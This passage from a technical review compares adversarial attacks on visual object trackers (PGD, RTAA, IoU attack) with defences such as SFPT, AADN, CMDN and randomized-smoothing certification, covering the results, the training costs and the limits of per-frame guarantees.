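SFPT also seems to be a better tracker overall, which makes its robustness harder to measure. On RGBT234, it scored higher under several perturbations than the base tracker did on clean video, reaching 64.8 at best. If its clean score is at least that high, PGD lowers its score by at least 21.2 points, compared with 24.2 for the base tracker. Resistance to the attack would then account for at most 3.0 points of SFPT's 8.6-point advantage under PGD. On LasHeR, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 7.5 out of 8.9 points.

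Ablation tests of SFPT at 1/255 suggest that adversarial training alone did not produce the gains. With a plain U-Net as the defence network, success on LasHeR was 50.1, slightly below the undefended tracker's 50.8. The full method reached 56.5, which fell to 53.5 when learned values replaced the text information.

### Other transformer trackers and drone trackers

Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training designed for single-object trackers in their 2025 study of FlyTrap. Feature-regularised training now partly fills that gap, but there appear to be no published results for adversarially retrained versions of MixFormer, OSTrack, MCITrack, LoRAT or SUTrack. SFPT is the closest to such retraining, but it keeps most of its base tracker frozen.

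The same is true of drone trackers. A review, *Siamese Object Tracking for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2022), recommended adding adversarial examples during training or fine-tuning. Later defences mostly put a network in front of the tracker. One of these, CMDN, learns to reconstruct masked images, apparently without attacked examples. When the cooling-shrinking attack was retrained to defeat each defence and applied to both the template and search crops, SiamRPN++ had a success score of 0.616 on OTB100 with CMDN and 0.403 with AADN. Without an attack, CMDN lowered the score from 0.695 to 0.644. The two networks differ in design, so the result does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, but it gives a baseline for judging retrained trackers.

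Liang and colleagues suggest adversarial training with an extra term that stabilises the gates in drone trackers such as AVTrack, but they report no results for a defended tracker. They tested how much the gates matter on DTB70, where their attack lowered AVTrack's success from 65.0 to 8.2. When they forced the gates to make the same decisions as on clean video, the attacked tracker scored 50.4. The tracker scored 37.0 on clean video when its gates were forced to make the decisions they had made under attack. Perfectly stable gates would therefore prevent about three quarters of the loss from this attack, and preventing the rest would require features that resist the perturbation.

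The next table compares the four approaches. The clean costs are changes in SiamRPN++'s success score on OTB100.

| Method | What learns | Attacks in training | Attacks in testing | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-regularised training | the tracking network | examples guided by the feature loss | adaptive attacks, not named in the abstract | "limited", no figure in the abstract |
| SFPT | adapters and added modules | one gradient step, limit of 1 or 4 levels | noise, FGSM, PGD, cooling-shrinking, IoU attack | not reported |
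| AADN | separate U-Nets | random noise and one gradient step | cooling-shrinking, DFA and IoU attack, also adaptive | −0.023 (template) or −0.055 (search region) |
| CMDN | a separate network | apparently none | cooling-shrinking, IoU attack and Ad²Attack, also adaptive | −0.051 |

### Single-frame training and attacks that build up

Trackers usually learn from pairs of crops, with the search region placed near the object's true position. During an attack, the tracker's last box determines that placement. Over $T$ frames, the attacker's problem is

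$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(b_t,\,y_t), \qquad b_t=f_\theta\big(z,\;C(I_t,b_{t-1})+\delta_t\big)$$

where $C$ cuts the search region from frame $I_t$ around the previous box $b_{t-1}$. Training on isolated pairs leaves out this dependence, along with any template or memory that the attack has contaminated.

Adversarial training covers only some of the perturbations within $\epsilon$. In principle, a tracker that resisted all of them on every crop would need no special training for video, provided its template stayed clean, because a perturbation carried over from earlier frames would still be within the limit. RTAA reuses its perturbation from frame to frame, so by the tenth frame it has taken about 100 gradient steps, compared with one in SFPT's training. In RTAA and SPARK, the total perturbation can also exceed the limit on each frame's new changes. Jia and colleagues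 argue that attacks designed for still images do poorly on trackers because they ignore the links between frames, which makes such attacks weak training material too.

Even a small chance of failure per frame makes failure likely over a long attack. A tracker with a 99% chance of surviving each attacked frame has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them, assuming the frames are independent.

Single-frame training can help against some accumulated noise. The closest evidence comes from the IoU attack, which carries part of its noise into the next frame. Against this attack, AADN recovered 61% of the success that SiamRPN++ lost on OTB100, and SFPT recovered 54% on LasHeR. But the IoU attack searches at random and is much weaker than RTAA, and there are no published results for either defence against RTAA or SPARK.

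Training a tracker on short sequences, with its own boxes placing the crops, would expose it to accumulating errors. It would also take a lot of computation, since nine frames with ten gradient steps each require 99 passes per update. Nine frames would cover only the start of a typical failure, because AVTrack's IoU first fell below 0.5 after an average of 25 frames on DTB70 and 95 on UAV123. But Liang and colleagues trained their attack on nine-frame segments and it still worked on full videos, so a defence trained on short segments might also generalise. Comparing time to failure under RTAA after both kinds of training, with equal computing time, would test this.

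### Certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change the output by more than a stated amount. No such guarantee appears to exist for single-object trackers. Xie and colleagues knew of none and point out that existing methods mainly protect against wrong class labels.

The leading method for classifiers, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for it. If the winning label has a probability of at least $p>\tfrac12$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

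$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With noise of 64 levels, a quarter of the colour range, and $p=0.99$, $R$ is about 149 levels. Changing all 195,075 colour values in a search region by one level gives a length of 442, so the guarantee would not cover even that faint change.

A box consists of numbers, so a smoothed tracker could return the median of each coordinate. If the attacker moves the input by at most $r$, the new median stays between the $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ quantiles of the outputs for the original input. With $r=\sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. *Detection as Regression* (2020) used median smoothing to certify object detectors. *DetectorGuard* (2021) provides a different guarantee for detectors, against patches that hide an object. That guarantee does not cover patches that draw a tracker's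 box to a false object.

A guarantee for one frame would not cover a whole video. The median bound compares clean and attacked outputs on the same crop, but even a small error within the bound moves the next crop. A proof for the whole video would have to cover every crop the attacker could cause and, if the tracker updates its template, every template it could store.

Speed is another obstacle. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time needed for prediction and certification as randomized smoothing's main weakness. *CMDN* lists SiamRPN++ at 107 frames per second, so running the tracker on 100 noisy copies in sequence would take about 0.9 seconds per frame. Using fewer copies saves time but makes robustness harder to certify at the same risk of a false guarantee.
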